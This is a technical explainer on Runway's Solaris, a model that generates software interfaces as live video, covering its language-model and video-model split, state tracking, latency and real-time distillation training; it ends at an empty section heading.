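# Runway's Solaris: a model that generates software interfaces frame by frame

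## What is Solaris, and what has Runway released?

Solaris is an experimental AI model that generates the interface of an app or website as live video. Runway, a company that sells AI tools for making and editing video, introduced it on 31 August 2026. In an ordinary app, program code specifies in advance what appears on the screen and what each button does. Solaris instead generates the picture itself, one frame after another, and each new frame depends on what the user has just clicked or dragged. A separate language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, determines what each action should do. Runway's term for Solaris is "interface world model": a model that generates both the look and the behaviour of an interface in response to the user. (The name has an earlier owner. Sun's Solaris, whose documentation Oracle hosts, is an operating system and has no connection with Runway's model.)

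One of Runway's demonstrations is a clothing shop. In *Introducing Solaris* (2026), Runway's post announcing the model, the shop is a picture of a showroom. The user supplies one photograph of themselves and uses the mouse to drag a shirt from a rack onto the photograph to try it on. The accompanying paper, *Solaris* (Alaluf, Geyer and colleagues, 2026), shows a similar sequence in stills. The user starts with a selfie and drags over a pair of red shoes, then a blue shirt. Each item changes the person's appearance and is added to a shopping cart. No one prepared a picture of this person in this shirt or wrote a function for putting shirts on people.

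A recording of that session would look like any other AI-generated clip. But Solaris generates the frames as the user acts, whereas an ordinary clip is finished before anyone watches it. The user might take the shirt first or drop the shoes on the floor, and the frames that follow have to fit that action.

Solaris also differs from the many AI tools that build apps on request. Runway's *Product Updates & Changelog* (2026) lists one of these, App Studio, released on 26 October, which builds and hosts a creative app from a plain-language description. *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that goes further and makes web pages, games and tools on the fly for any prompt. Both tools produce software, and the user's clicks then run that software. Solaris never produces a finished app, so the model has to keep generating for as long as the session lasts.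 This is one reason it costs more to run than a page built once.

### How a coded interface works

Most interfaces start as a designer's mockup, which a developer translates into code. On the web, this means HTML for the content, CSS for the styling and JavaScript for the behaviour. The browser reads the code, calculates where every element goes and paints the pixels, and the operating system displays the browser's window alongside other open windows.

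When the user clicks "Add to cart", the operating system passes the pointer's position to the browser. The browser finds the element under the pointer and runs the function the developer attached to it. The function adds an item to a list, the total changes, and the browser repaints that part of the page. *Simulating a neural operating system with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite* (Shin, Eslami and Sewak, 2025) notes that developers code every button, menu and window beforehand. The list of items is stored as data, separately from the picture of the cart, so it stays correct even when the cart is off the screen.

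Runway objects to having to convert a design into code before the design can do anything. It calls code in this role an "intermediate representation" and argues that the conversion limits an interface's behaviour to what the developers thought of in advance and its appearance to what the code can express.

The first half of that claim seems right as a description, but the trait it describes is also a large part of why people trust software. A bank's customers want the transfer button to do one thing. The second half needs qualification, because a web page can display a photograph of a showroom at full quality; the code only has to point to the image file. Ordinary code can't easily let the visitor lift a shirt out of the photograph. Runway also overstates the change when it says Solaris eliminates the intermediate representation. Text prompts specify what a click or a drag means in a given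 scene, so Solaris still relies on written descriptions for some of what code used to do.

### World models and video diffusion

*Introducing General World Models* (Germanidis, 2023) defines a world model as an AI system that builds an internal picture of an environment and uses it to work out what could happen there next. If someone pushes a cup near the edge of a table, for example, a good world model predicts that the cup will fall. The environment can be a video game, a road or a robot's workbench. For Solaris, it is the screen, which the user acts on by clicking and dragging.

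In symbols, a model of this general kind generates the frame $x_t$ by sampling from

$$p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1},\; a_1, \dots, a_t,\; c)$$

where $x_1$ to $x_{t-1}$ are the frames so far, $a_1$ to $a_t$ are the user's actions up to now, and $c$ stands for any other guidance, such as a text prompt. Two features of the formula carry over to everything else about Solaris. The frames already on the screen are part of the input, so a mistake in one frame can feed into the next. And the output is a sample from a range of plausible frames, where a coded interface would compute one specified result.

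Most AI video comes from diffusion models, which don't naturally generate video one frame at a time. In training, a diffusion model learns to recover clean videos from versions to which developers have added random noise. To make a new clip, it starts from pure noise with the dimensions of the entire clip and, guided by the prompt, removes a little of the noise in each of dozens of passes, called denoising steps. It usually works on a compressed numerical form of the video, called a latent, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end. All the frames sharpen together, so the end of the clip can influence the beginning.

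Generating all the frames together works well for making a consistent clip but poorly for an interface. It is slow, since Alaluf and colleagues say a clip takes seconds or minutes to generate. It also prevents the model from responding to input partway through. If the third frame isn't finished until the hundredth is, a click after the third frame can't affect the frames that follow. DeepLearning.AI's article *Coherent, Interactive Worlds* draws the same contrast for an earlier Runway model, GWM-1, which generates one frame at a time from the past frames and the control inputs. This is called autoregressive generation, and Solaris uses it too.

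### Solaris among Runway's other models

Runway has been working towards this since December 2023, when Germanidis, later one of the Solaris authors, announced a long-term research programme on "general world models" and described Gen-2, the company's video generator at the time, as a very early and limited example. The first model family to carry the name, GWM-1, came two years later. According to Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (11 December 2025), it is built on the video model Gen-4.5, runs in real time and comes in three separately trained variants, one each for explorable environments, talking characters and robotics.

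Solaris also starts from Gen-4.5. Runway writes that Solaris "follows the path" of GWM-1, which leaves it unclear whether Solaris reuses anything from GWM-1 besides the approach.

On 3 September 2026, three days after Solaris, Runway showed GWM Worlds 2, a successor to the explorable-environment variant. Users steer it with written actions and camera movements, and it produces 720p video with sound at 24 frames per second. Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) lists "generative design and interfaces" among the things the model might lead to. Runway made GWM Worlds 2 from an audio-video generator, and it is a different model from Solaris, so its frame rate is not evidence about Solaris.

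### What is public, and what is missing

Runway published the post on 31 August and the paper on 1 September, along with demonstrations and a form for requesting early access. The paper has 21 authors, all at Runway, and repeats most of the post's text. It mainly adds a short comparison with earlier systems and a diagram of how Solaris's parts fit together.

Besides the clothing shop, the demonstrations include a living room where the user moves a lamp and puts new fabric on a sofa, a salad that the user makes by dragging ingredients into a bowl, and a combustion lesson where the user holds a flame against different materials. Others show a car whose bonnet opens and the Eiffel Tower at different times of day. In another, the same drag across an X-ray of a hand either zooms in on the wrist or measures the hand. Runway picked these examples, and it doesn't report how many attempts each one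 took or how often the model gets such interactions wrong.

The engineering details are thin:

| Detail | What Runway has disclosed about Solaris |
|---|---|
| Resolution | A target of 720p |
| Frame rate | "Interactive speeds", with no number |
| Delay after an action | No measurement; half a second given as roughly the point where interaction stops feeling interactive |
| Running cost | Far below a standard video diffusion model, above a page built once; no price |
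| Size | Built on Gen-4.5; no parameter count |
| Training data | Nothing |
| Language model | Its role, but not which model it is |
| Weights | None released |

Runway names three aims for Solaris: real-time interaction, a session that stays coherent from start to finish, and picture quality that holds up at 720p. That resolution is normally 1,280 by 720 pixels, less than half the pixel count of a full-HD monitor. Only the picture-quality aim includes a figure, and Runway has published no measurements of how well the model meets any of the three.

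The missing speed figures matter most, because Solaris would have to respond quickly to work as an interface at all. The half-second figure is easy to misread. It is a threshold that any such system has to beat, and Runway hasn't published a measurement showing by how much Solaris beats it. The company does publish speed figures for other models. For Runway Characters, its system for talking avatars, Runway's *Research Papers* gives 24 frames per second, 37 milliseconds of model time per frame and 1.75 seconds between the end of the user's speech and the start of the reply. As those figures show, a frame rate alone wouldn't establish how quickly Solaris responds, because smooth video can still respond late.

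The cost is nearly as unclear. A model "orders of magnitude cheaper" than standard video diffusion could still be expensive for a shop with a million visitors. The Rundown's *Runway's Solaris tests whether live AI video can become an interface*, an outside account of the launch, reasonably notes that judging the tradeoff requires the cost of a session and some evidence of its value.

### Availability

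Solaris is not available to the public. At the launch, Runway said it was working with "key partners" on a public release, but gave no date. Its changelog lists dozens of releases from 15 September to 20 November 2026, including new image models, advertising tools and a plugin for the video editor DaVinci Resolve, but not Solaris. Runway could still be running private trials with partners, since a public changelog might well leave those out.

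As of October, Runway's home page, titled *Building Real-World Intelligence*, presented three platforms, one each for creative work, developers and robotics. The site's menu lists Solaris under "Research". As of November, the company's list of publications had no second Solaris paper.

Runway still builds its own software with code, though people write less of it. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Building a Software Factory* that AI agents drove 38% of the code changes the company merged in October, up from 0.1% in June. Alvarez also co-wrote the Solaris paper.

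### Is it an operating system?

Runway opened its announcement by asking what happens when an operating system generates apps and websites as people use them. The company says that every operating system so far has dictated what appears on the screen and what happens when someone acts on it, and that Solaris "renders that layer directly".

Textbooks describe an operating system's job differently, and drawing the screen is a small part of it. According to *Operating system interfaces* (Cox, Kaashoek and Morris, 2010), an operating system shares one computer among many programs, manages the hardware so that a word processor doesn't have to be written for a particular video card, and gives programs controlled ways to exchange data. *Operating Systems* (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2018) has chapters on processes, memory, devices, disks and authentication.

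If the shopper buys the blue shirt, the computer has to check that the shop has permission to see the selfie before reading it from the disk. It also has to divide the processor and memory between the shop and other open programs, keep those programs from accessing the card number, and save the receipt. Neither the post nor the paper describes Solaris doing any of these jobs. The model itself needs a conventional operating system to allocate processors and memory. Runway acknowledges part of this in its list of limitations, where it writes that a generated interface still has to work inside "the rest of the software stack".

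The label makes more sense if it refers only to what the user sees of an operating system: the desktop, the windows and the way they respond. Runway's closing remarks suggest this reading. There, Runway calls Solaris an early step toward "a new operating layer" and imagines a future computer that would generate whatever interface a task needs, so that people no longer open one app for shopping and another for the news. Shin and colleagues at Google had already described a 2025 prototype as simulating an operating system, and there too the AI-generated part was the screens. The abstract of the Solaris paper doesn't use the term and mentions only interfaces.

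## How does a click or drag change what appears on the screen?

Two models produce Solaris's response to an action. In a diagram from the paper by Alaluf and colleagues, the user acts on the current frame with a mouse and keyboard. A language model holds the state of the session, meaning whatever the system has to remember about it, and specifies what each action should mean. The world model, a video generator that Runway adapted from Gen-4.5, draws the result, and the user then acts on the new frame.

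In that diagram Runway calls the whole stack Solaris, but elsewhere in the paper it uses the name only for the bottom level. Calling the bottom level "the video model" is clearer.

Other developers split the work in a similar way in LingBot-World 2.0, an interactive world model. According to the survey *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a language model that accepts images interprets the scene and the user's input and proposes what should happen next. A video generator then draws it.

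### The next frame as a formula

Runway explains the process only in words, but the words fit the general formula for world models with one change. This is a reconstruction:

$$x_t \sim p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t},\; a_{\le t},\; c_t)$$

The sign $\sim$ means that the model samples the next frame, $x_t$. The sample still depends on the earlier frames, now written $x_{<t}$, and on the user's actions so far, $a_{\le t}$. The guidance $c$ is now $c_t$, the text prompt in force at this moment, because Solaris's language model can replace the prompt mid-session. Replacing it doesn't change the video model's weights, $\theta$, which are the numbers set by training. Fan and colleagues, whose survey also gives the general formula, point out that rewriting a prompt doesn't change what a video model has learned about how things move and react. For example, a prompt about zips won't help much if the model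 never learned how a zip opens.

The formula contains no future actions, because in a live session the user hasn't made them yet. The same restriction applies in training, where Runway credits it with teaching the model how actions lead to visible results. Suppose a training example shows someone dragging a lamp across a room. If the model received the whole drag at once, it could use the end point to work out the middle, but it wouldn't have the end point in live use. Because it receives only the drag so far, it has to learn what a half-finished drag looks like.

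### One drag, two results

In Runway's clearest example, a user drags across an X-ray of a hand. In one sequence, the drag zooms in on the wrist. In another, the same drag from the same frame measures the hand.

Both sequences have the same earlier frames and the same actions. Random sampling causes some variation, but it wouldn't reliably turn a zoom into a measurement, so the difference must come from the prompt. Runway hasn't published the two prompts, but they might be as simple as "dragging magnifies the area under the pointer" and "dragging measures the distance covered".

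Before the drag, the video model has one of these prompts and is generating frames of an X-ray that hardly changes. When the user presses the button and starts to move, those actions are added to the input for the next frame. With the zoom prompt, that frame is likely to show the wrist slightly larger, while with the measuring prompt, the hand should stay the same size and some sign of a measurement should appear. Each frame becomes part of the input for the one after it, so a zoom that has begun tends to continue. When the user lets go, the release is also added to the input, and the image stops changing much.

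In an image editor, too, the same drag can magnify or measure, depending on whether the magnifier or ruler tool is active. But a programmer had to write a function for each of the editor's tools, while Solaris needs only a sentence for each meaning, so adding more meanings takes little work. However, the editor's ruler calculates a distance, whereas Solaris draws something that looks like a measurement but may not be correct. The editor's toolbar also shows which tool is active. Runway doesn't explain how someone looking at the X-ray would know what a drag will do, or who chose between the two meanings.

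Prompts had a similar role in Runway's earlier model GWM-1. Runway wrote that a prompt to ride a bike keeps the user on the ground, while a prompt to fly lets them move through the sky.

### What the language model does

Runway gives the language model four jobs, one of which is to interpret requests. One example in the paper is "Change the color of the couch." That request doesn't name a color, so in Runway's account the language model has to supply one before the video model can draw it.

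It also determines whether an action should modify the current scene or lead to a new one. Similarly, a coded website can use a script to update part of a page or a link to open another page. When the user opens the car's bonnet, the rest of the car should stay the same, but a new scene should replace most of the old picture. Runway doesn't describe how the system switches scenes, such as whether it starts again from a fresh image.

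The language model's third job is to define what happens when the user does nothing, which Runway describes as making the world "feel alive". An idle web page can stay unchanged, but Solaris keeps generating new frames even without a new action. In the living-room example, the reflections shift with the light.

Finally, the language model writes prompts for the video model. Runway describes no other link between the two, so whatever the language model has worked out has to be put into words. It is easier to describe in words what should happen than exactly where. *Programmable World Model* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that a text description doesn't by itself fix an object's position, size or orientation. Solaris partly avoids this problem because the video model also receives the mouse actions. A prompt can establish that lamps move when someone drags them, and the drag then shows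 where a particular lamp should go.

### Turning a cat into a paintbrush

In Runway's most unusual example, objects in the picture become tools. After the user clicks on a cat, clicking on something else gives it the color and texture of the cat's fur. Clicking on a painting might let the user draw in its style.

Photo editors have similar tools that pick up a color or copy a patch of the image. But a patch of fur copied onto a teapot looks flat. The video model would have to draw fur that follows the curve of the spout and catches the light of the room, without anyone having written code for that effect.

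This example is also harder for the system than the X-ray, because the first click changes what the second one means. After the user clicks on the cat, the language model could write a new prompt that makes later clicks apply tabby fur. Alternatively, one prompt could set out the general rule from the start, and the video model would have to infer from the earlier frames and clicks that the user picked the cat. The second method is faster because it needs no new prompt between clicks, but the video model has to retain the choice for as long as the user keeps painting. Runway doesn't say which method Solaris uses.

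### How often does the language model step in?

It is also unclear whether the language model runs every time the user does something. According to the caption of the paper's diagram, the language model specifies what "each action" should mean, which suggests that it does. The Rundown likewise describes the language model as interpreting the action, deciding on the result and prompting the video model. But according to the paper's method section, text prompts specify what clicks and drags mean "in a particular scene", which sounds more like a set of rules written beforehand.

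The language model is probably too slow to run for every frame. At 24 frames per second, a common rate for video, a new frame is due about every 42 milliseconds. Runway hasn't given a rate for Solaris, but it has discussed the problem for GWM Worlds 2, its explorable-world model. Runway says that typing instructions would be too slow and that even language models with vision can't react within tens of milliseconds. The live demo of GWM Worlds 2 avoids the delay by tying keys and mouse buttons to prompts written in advance, so the W key might stand for "The character moves forward." But Runway got better quality when it wrote out all the actions before the video began, because those prompts could describe much more of the scene.

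Running the language model once per action is more realistic, given that Runway puts the limit for interaction at around half a second. But a shirt that stayed on its rack for half a second after the user began to drag it would still feel stuck. In the most plausible design, the video model would make the shirt follow the pointer immediately, using the prompt it already has, and the language model would run when the user lets go, to register that the shirt is now in the cart. This would fit most of what Runway has written, but Runway hasn't confirmed it.

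How open-ended Solaris is depends partly on when the language model runs. If it writes all the rules beforehand and the user does something they don't cover, such as dropping the shirt into a plant pot, the screen shows whatever outcome the video model predicts. If the language model runs after each action, it can take the plant pot into account, but the response is slower.

### Where are the contents of the cart?

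In the clothing store, the red shoes and the blue shirt both go into the cart. A shop written in code would store them as a list, separate from the image on the screen. Solaris could hold that information in at least two places.

The first is the picture itself. As long as recent frames show a cart with red shoes in it, the video model can copy the cart into the next frame. This could work for a while, but it is a weak form of memory. GWM Worlds 2, for example, permanently keeps its first frame and opening prompt but only a limited number of recent frames, dropping the oldest as new ones arrive. Runway doesn't say whether Solaris does the same. If it does, a cart that has been off the screen for long enough would no longer be in the video model's input. The shoes might survive because the person is still wearing them, but their size, their price and any discount code would be lost. Huang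 and colleagues make the general point that a world model's state has to include things that are off the screen and things that have no appearance, such as an inventory.

The other candidate is the language model, which probably keeps the record of the cart, since it holds the state of the session according to the caption of the paper's diagram. It is unclear whether the record is an exact list or a loose summary in the language model's running text.

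Either kind of record can fail to match the picture. Fan and colleagues observe that a stored record only helps if the generator can use it and changes its output as a result. The language model could record that the shoes are in the cart while the video model draws the cart empty. The record can also be wrong, for example if the user lets go of the shirt slightly too early and the video model draws it falling to the floor. If the language model receives only the mouse movements, it might add the shirt to the cart anyway. The language model would need to check the frames to catch the mistake, and Runway doesn't say whether it receives them.

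Huang and colleagues built a system that avoids part of this problem by keeping the record in an ordinary program. An AI agent writes the rules of a game as code, a small engine runs them and keeps track of every character, and a video model only draws what the engine specifies. In tests on combat scenes, the system scored 94% on showing the right number of living characters and 98% on showing the dead ones as dead. The picture can still be wrong when the record is right, but there is a reliable record to go back to. A shop built on Solaris could also have a reliable record if its language model were connected to a normal shopping database, but neither Runway's post nor its paper describes such a connection.

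### Clicks, drags and typing

Runway says that Solaris treats user input as conditioning, "the same way it treats text or images", but doesn't explain how it converts a drag into a form the network can process. It could supply the pointer's coordinates for each frame, draw the pointer into the picture, or describe the action in words. Earlier interface models used different methods. A description like "the user drags the lamp to the left" isn't precise enough to make the lamp follow the pointer closely, so the video model probably receives positions in some form.

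The keyboard's role is less certain. The paper's abstract mentions only mouse interactions. The diagram adds a keyboard, and the method section describes what happens as the user "clicks, drags or types". None of the demonstration captions mentions typing.

A user might type a request, such as asking for a new sofa fabric, which the language model would only have to read. But if a user typed an address into a delivery form, the right letters would have to appear one by one and stay there. Runway names stable text as one of the hardest problems for generated video, so Solaris may not be able to handle the form.

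### Does one model generate every response?

Runway's paper gives two accounts of how Solaris responds to the user, and they conflict if taken literally. The introduction says that a "single world model" generates every frame and every response, and that Solaris handles rendering and interactions "jointly". Later, the paper says that a language model determines the behavior and that the two models "separate reasoning from rendering".

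The first claim is correct if it refers to what appears on the screen. A browser uses separate components to lay out text, play video and run animations. In Solaris, one network draws every pixel of every response, and individual buttons don't have their own software.

The language model sets the rule for what a drag does, but the video model also seems to fill in much of the resulting behavior. In one of Runway's phone demonstrations, the user drags a clownfish to a new place and a diver follows it. In another, the user drags a skateboard upward and the rider jumps. A prompt might have to say that dragging moves the board, but it probably doesn't have to explain how the rider bends their knees.

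It is unclear how much the language model and the video model each contribute. One way to find out would be to run the same interactions with a fixed prompt and no language model, then compare the results. Runway hasn't published such a test, and Fan and colleagues report the same gap for LingBot-World 2.0. The test would also help with fixing mistakes. If a user drags to zoom but the drag measures the hand instead, the language model may have misinterpreted the drag, or the video model may have failed to draw the zoom, and these faults need different fixes.

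### Is the intermediate representation gone?

The prompts also undercut Runway's claim to have eliminated the intermediate representation, because a written rule between a designer's idea and a working interface is an intermediate representation in the usual sense.

Runway's claim of "no loss" is more plausible for an interface's appearance. A designer can give Solaris a picture of a showroom, and the video model starts from that picture. No one has to rebuild the showroom from boxes, fonts and style rules, which avoids losing detail in that step. "No loss" is still an overstatement, because video models usually work on latents, which are compressed versions of frames that leave out some detail. Runway doesn't say how much detail Solaris loses this way.

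Solaris takes its behavior from written prompts instead of code. Prompts are quicker to write and cover cases that their author never listed. For example, "Dragging clothes onto the person dresses them" applies to a scarf as well as a shirt. But Huang and colleagues warn that prompting for an outcome doesn't create a rule that later interactions will consistently follow. Code that adds one item to the cart for each drop does so every time. The same instruction in a prompt only makes the right frame more likely, and the model has to generate that frame again for each drop.

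## How can a video model respond in real time?

At 24 frames per second, Solaris has about 42 milliseconds for each frame. Alaluf and colleagues give a half-second limit for an interaction, which equals 12 frames. Some reports of the launch misread that half second as the time Solaris takes to generate each frame, which would allow only two frames per second.

A standard video diffusion model misses both limits by a wide margin. Runway converted its model in three stages. It taught the model to generate frames in order, cut the number of denoising steps from dozens to a few, and then trained the fast model on its own output.

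### Frame rate and delay

Latency, the delay between an action and the first frame that reflects it, can be long even when the frame rate is high. Runway's talking avatars, Runway Characters, need 37 milliseconds of model time per frame but take 1.75 seconds to start replying. According to Runway's *Building Runway Characters* (2026), 1,185 milliseconds of that delay come from the voice agent, the software that processes the user's speech and generates the answer. The video system takes the other 567 milliseconds, and the network can add 400 more.

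The 37 milliseconds per frame is an average. The model generates four frames together in 151 milliseconds, and Runway divides that time by four. A separate decoder takes another 119 milliseconds to turn the latents into pixels. The decoder works on one group of frames while the model generates the next, so decoding doesn't lower the frame rate. But each group still has to go through both steps, which takes 270 milliseconds.

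If Solaris worked the same way, a click that arrived just after the model had started on a group would wait up to 167 milliseconds for the next group to begin, then another 270 for generation and decoding. That would use up to 437 of the 500 milliseconds, before any delay from the network or the language model. Runway hasn't said how many frames Solaris generates at once, and smaller groups would shorten the wait.

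Speeding up the model doesn't always shorten this delay. *Runway Characters* (Agarwal, Andeer et al., 2026) reports a median of 2.1 seconds between the end of the user's speech and the reply, of which the video system accounts for 0.49 seconds. Shortening each generation step from 159 to 147 milliseconds didn't make the reply come sooner, because the system spent the saved time waiting for the next piece of audio.

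Opening a session takes even longer. In live sessions of Characters, the first frames appeared 5.4 to 9.9 seconds after a server picked up the request. An online shop that took that long to open would lose some visitors. Runway hasn't said how long Solaris takes to start a session.

### Generating frames in order

Ten days after the launch, Runway described its training methods in more detail in *Towards Instant Video Generation* (2026), a post about its real-time models in general. The post mentions Solaris as a recent release and gives Gen-4.5 as an example of a starting model. Its training stages match those in the Solaris paper, so Solaris probably uses much the same recipe, but the post doesn't confirm every detail. Runway's models do differ in places; for example, the post describes keeping all the generated latents available to the model, while GWM Worlds 2 discards older ones.

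The first stage is to make the model causal, so that each frame depends only on earlier ones. A video diffusion model divides the latents into small patches, and an operation called attention lets each patch use information from the others. Attention is ordinarily bidirectional, so a patch in the third frame can use information from the hundredth. A causal model adds a mask that stops each patch from using information from later frames.

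The model then has to learn to generate each frame without seeing later ones. Runway uses a method called teacher forcing, in which the model receives the real earlier frames of a training video and learns to generate the next one. The "teacher" is the real video, not a second model. If the video shows someone dragging a lamp, the model might receive the first half of the drag and have to draw the lamp a little further along. Even if it draws the frame badly, its next exercise starts from real frames again.

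Causal generation also saves computation. Later frames can't affect earlier ones, so the model's intermediate results for a finished frame stay valid. The model can store them in a KV cache (named for the "keys" and "values" used in attention) and reuse them for each new frame. NVIDIA's *Autoregressive Video Gen*, an overview of the field, notes that a bidirectional model can't do this because each update to the later frames can change its results for the earlier ones.

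The cache can't grow forever, though. In Runway Characters, it holds some permanent entries, written once per session, and the six most recent latents. Each latent covers four frames, so together they cover exactly one second of video. That may be enough for a talking face, but generating an interface requires remembering more.

### Cutting the number of denoising steps

A causal model is still slow if each frame takes dozens of denoising steps. Characters takes about 38 milliseconds to run one step on a group of four frames. At that rate, 50 steps would take 1.9 seconds to produce a sixth of a second of video.

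Runway's answer is distillation, which trains a fast student model to match a slow teacher. The particular method, distribution matching distillation, builds on the way diffusion models learn in the first place. Let $x$ be a real video in latent form and $\epsilon$ random noise. Training mixes the two:

$$z_\tau = \alpha_\tau x + \sigma_\tau \epsilon$$

Here $\tau$ is the noise level, and the numbers $\alpha_\tau$ and $\sigma_\tau$ set how much of the video and how much of the noise go into the mixture $z_\tau$. The network, written $\epsilon_\theta$, sees the mixture and the noise level and guesses the noise. Training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to make this error small:

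$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_\tau,\tau) - \epsilon \rVert^2\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many videos, noise levels and samples of noise. For a single number in the latent, suppose the true value is 0.8, the noise is −0.5, and the weights are $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\sigma = 0.8$. The network receives 0.48 − 0.40 = 0.08. If it guesses that the noise was −0.4, it is off by 0.1, and the squared error is 0.01. (Runway's post mentions flow matching, a related scheme with a different target for the guess, but the reasoning below carries over.)

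A network that can guess the noise can also tell which way a noisy video should change to look more like real ones. That direction is called the score:

$$s(z_\tau,\tau) = \nabla_{z_\tau} \log p(z_\tau) \approx -\frac{\epsilon_\theta(z_\tau,\tau)}{\sigma_\tau}$$

In words, the score points toward more probable videos, and the way to get there is to take away the predicted noise.

Distribution matching distillation uses three networks: the student, the teacher and a critic. The teacher is frozen, meaning that its weights no longer change, and it supplies the score for videos of the kind it learned from. The critic starts as a copy of a trained diffusion model but keeps training on the student's output, so it supplies the score for the student's videos. Each round of training goes as follows:

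1. The student generates a video $\hat x$ in a few steps.
2. The training program adds noise to it, giving $\hat z_\tau$.
3. The teacher and the critic each estimate the score at $\hat z_\tau$.
4. The student's weights $\phi$ change so that its output moves in the direction of the teacher's score minus the critic's.
5. The critic trains on the student's output, using the denoising objective above.

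The gradient for the fourth step is:

$$\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}_{\text{DMD}} \approx -\mathbb{E}\left[\left(s_{\text{teacher}}(\hat z_\tau,\tau) - s_{\text{critic}}(\hat z_\tau,\tau)\right)\frac{\partial \hat x}{\partial \phi}\right]$$

The last factor, $\partial \hat x / \partial \phi$, measures how the video changes when the student's weights change. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights against the gradient. The formula comes from the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions. This divergence is the average of $\log p_{\text{student}} - \log p_{\text{teacher}}$ over the student's outputs. The slope of each logarithm is a score, so training can reduce the gap by comparing the two scores.

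The critic is needed to keep the student's videos varied. Suppose a video is a single number, the teacher's videos cluster around 0 and the student's around 2, and both clusters have a spread of 1. The score at any point is then the cluster's center minus the point. For a student output of 3, the teacher's score is −3 and the critic's is −1, a difference of −2. For an output of 1, the scores are −1 and +1, and the difference is again −2. So the whole cluster shifts toward 0 and keeps its spread. With the teacher's score alone, every output would move to 0, and the student would make the same video every time.

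Much of this method goes back to CausVid, a model from MIT and Adobe that *From Slow Bidirectional to Fast Autoregressive Video Diffusion Models* introduced (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The teacher model took 219 seconds to generate a 128-frame clip and displayed nothing until the whole clip was finished. The student model used four denoising steps instead of 50. It produced its first output after 1.3 seconds and continued at about 9.4 frames per second on a single GPU. Faster generation shortens the wait roughly 16-fold, and showing frames before the clip is complete shortens it by another factor of ten.

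CausVid's most useful idea was to train a causal student with a bidirectional teacher. The teacher can use future frames because it is only needed during training, when the whole clip already exists. Yin and colleagues also tried a causal teacher, but the student inherited its weaknesses and scored 61.7 for frame quality, compared with 64.4 with the bidirectional teacher. Runway's post also describes a frozen bidirectional teacher.

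Students are worse than their teachers in some ways. CausVid's frames scored slightly better than its teacher's, but its videos flickered more and varied less. Alaluf and colleagues write that Solaris preserves the visual quality of its teacher, but they give no measurement. Runway is more cautious about GWM Worlds 2, which it also made by converting a bidirectional model. The company writes that real-time generation "still trades fidelity for speed" and that fast camera turns can degrade textures and shapes.

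### Why small errors grow

A live session can last for thousands of frames, and any of them can introduce an error. Suppose a label on the screen has a 99.9% chance of staying unchanged in each new frame. Its chance of staying unchanged for $n$ frames is then $0.999^n$. At 24 frames per second, that is 79% after ten seconds (240 frames) and 24% after a minute (1,440 frames). For the label to have a 90% chance of lasting ten minutes, the chance of a change in each frame would have to be about 1 in 137,000.

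These figures are illustrative and don't measure any real model. They assume each frame carries an independent risk of error, but in practice the frames are linked. Once a letter has changed, the next frame is likely to copy the wrong letter. A coded page doesn't have this problem because it redraws the label from stored text each time.

A small error in one frame can make an error in the next more likely. A model trained by teacher forcing learns only to continue real frames. In live use it has to continue its own, which may be slightly blurred or a little too bright. It wasn't trained on such frames, so it does worse on them, and its next frame is even further from the training data. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias. *Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that CausVid's colors become more and more saturated as the video goes on. Runway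 notes that a language model, by contrast, can correct itself in its next sentence.

Still, a video can turn out differently without getting worse. Agarwal and colleagues ran Characters repeatedly on the same inputs. The runs were identical for the first 21 frames, less than a second, and then diverged because of tiny numerical differences. After ten seconds, two runs of the same software differed as much, pixel by pixel, as runs of two different versions. Yet the lip movements matched the speech equally well in all of them. That is good enough for a talking face, but in an interface, such differences could mean that two people who made the same clicks saw different screens.

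### Training on the model's own output

Letting a model make mistakes during training prepares it to handle them later. Runway distills its real-time models in two phases, which differ in the frames the student continues from. In the first, which Runway calls off-policy, the student gets real earlier frames, and the teacher and critic steer its predictions. This uses little memory and gives the student a good start. But Runway found this phase wasn't enough, because errors soon lead to situations that the training didn't cover.

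In the second, on-policy phase, the student generates a whole sequence, with each new latent becoming part of the context for the next. This is a rollout, and it works just as live use does. If the student blurs a sleeve in one frame, it has to continue from the blurred sleeve, and the training signal can then teach it to sharpen the sleeve again instead of smearing it further. Runway says that most of the improvement comes from this phase. (NeuralOS, an earlier model that imitates a computer desktop, used a related technique called scheduled sampling.)

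Self Forcing, from Adobe and the University of Texas at Austin, is an earlier published version of the idea. Huang, Li and colleagues argue that CausVid's distillation matched the wrong distribution because it trained on predictions made from noisy copies of real frames. Their student model generates a complete clip from its own frames, and the loss applies to the clip as a whole. Tracking how every step affected every later frame would take too much memory, so they adjust the weights through only one randomly chosen denoising step per clip position and treat the earlier frames as fixed.

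The researchers compared the training methods on the same base model. CausVid and Self Forcing ran at the same speed, but Self Forcing scored 84.31 on VBench, an automated benchmark of video quality, against 81.20 for CausVid. In a second comparison, more relevant to interfaces, they generated one latent at a time instead of three, which takes more steps per clip and gives errors more chances to build up. The score of a student distilled on real context fell from 82.32 to 78.12, while Self Forcing's fell only from 84.31 to 84.26.

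Generating one latent at a time would suit an interface because it reduced the delay before the first frame from 0.69 to 0.45 seconds. But it also cut the frame rate from 17 to 8.9 frames per second, so frame rate alone is a poor measure of responsiveness.

Long rollouts are hard to train on from the start because, if the student drifts early, its later video may be so unlike anything the teacher would produce that the teacher's guidance no longer helps. Runway therefore begins with short rollouts and lengthens them as the student improves, which it found works better than a fixed length.

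None of this guarantees a stable session. Self Forcing videos still deteriorate when they run much longer than the training clips. Several newer methods delay this by having the student generate a long video and then training it on short stretches of that video. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) notes that color shifts and blurring have appeared even in models whose training matched live use, so a mismatch between the two doesn't explain all of the damage.

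Distribution matching also has a limitation for interfaces, because it trains the student to produce videos that look like the teacher's. If a price tag changes from $40 to $49 and stays sharp, the video may look just as plausible, so the teacher's and critic's outputs may differ too little to correct the price. Training on rollouts should help keep the tag legible, but something else has to keep it correct. Users are also unpredictable, and a model trained on tidy drags across a showroom may not respond as well when someone shakes the mouse for a minute.

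### How fast are current systems?

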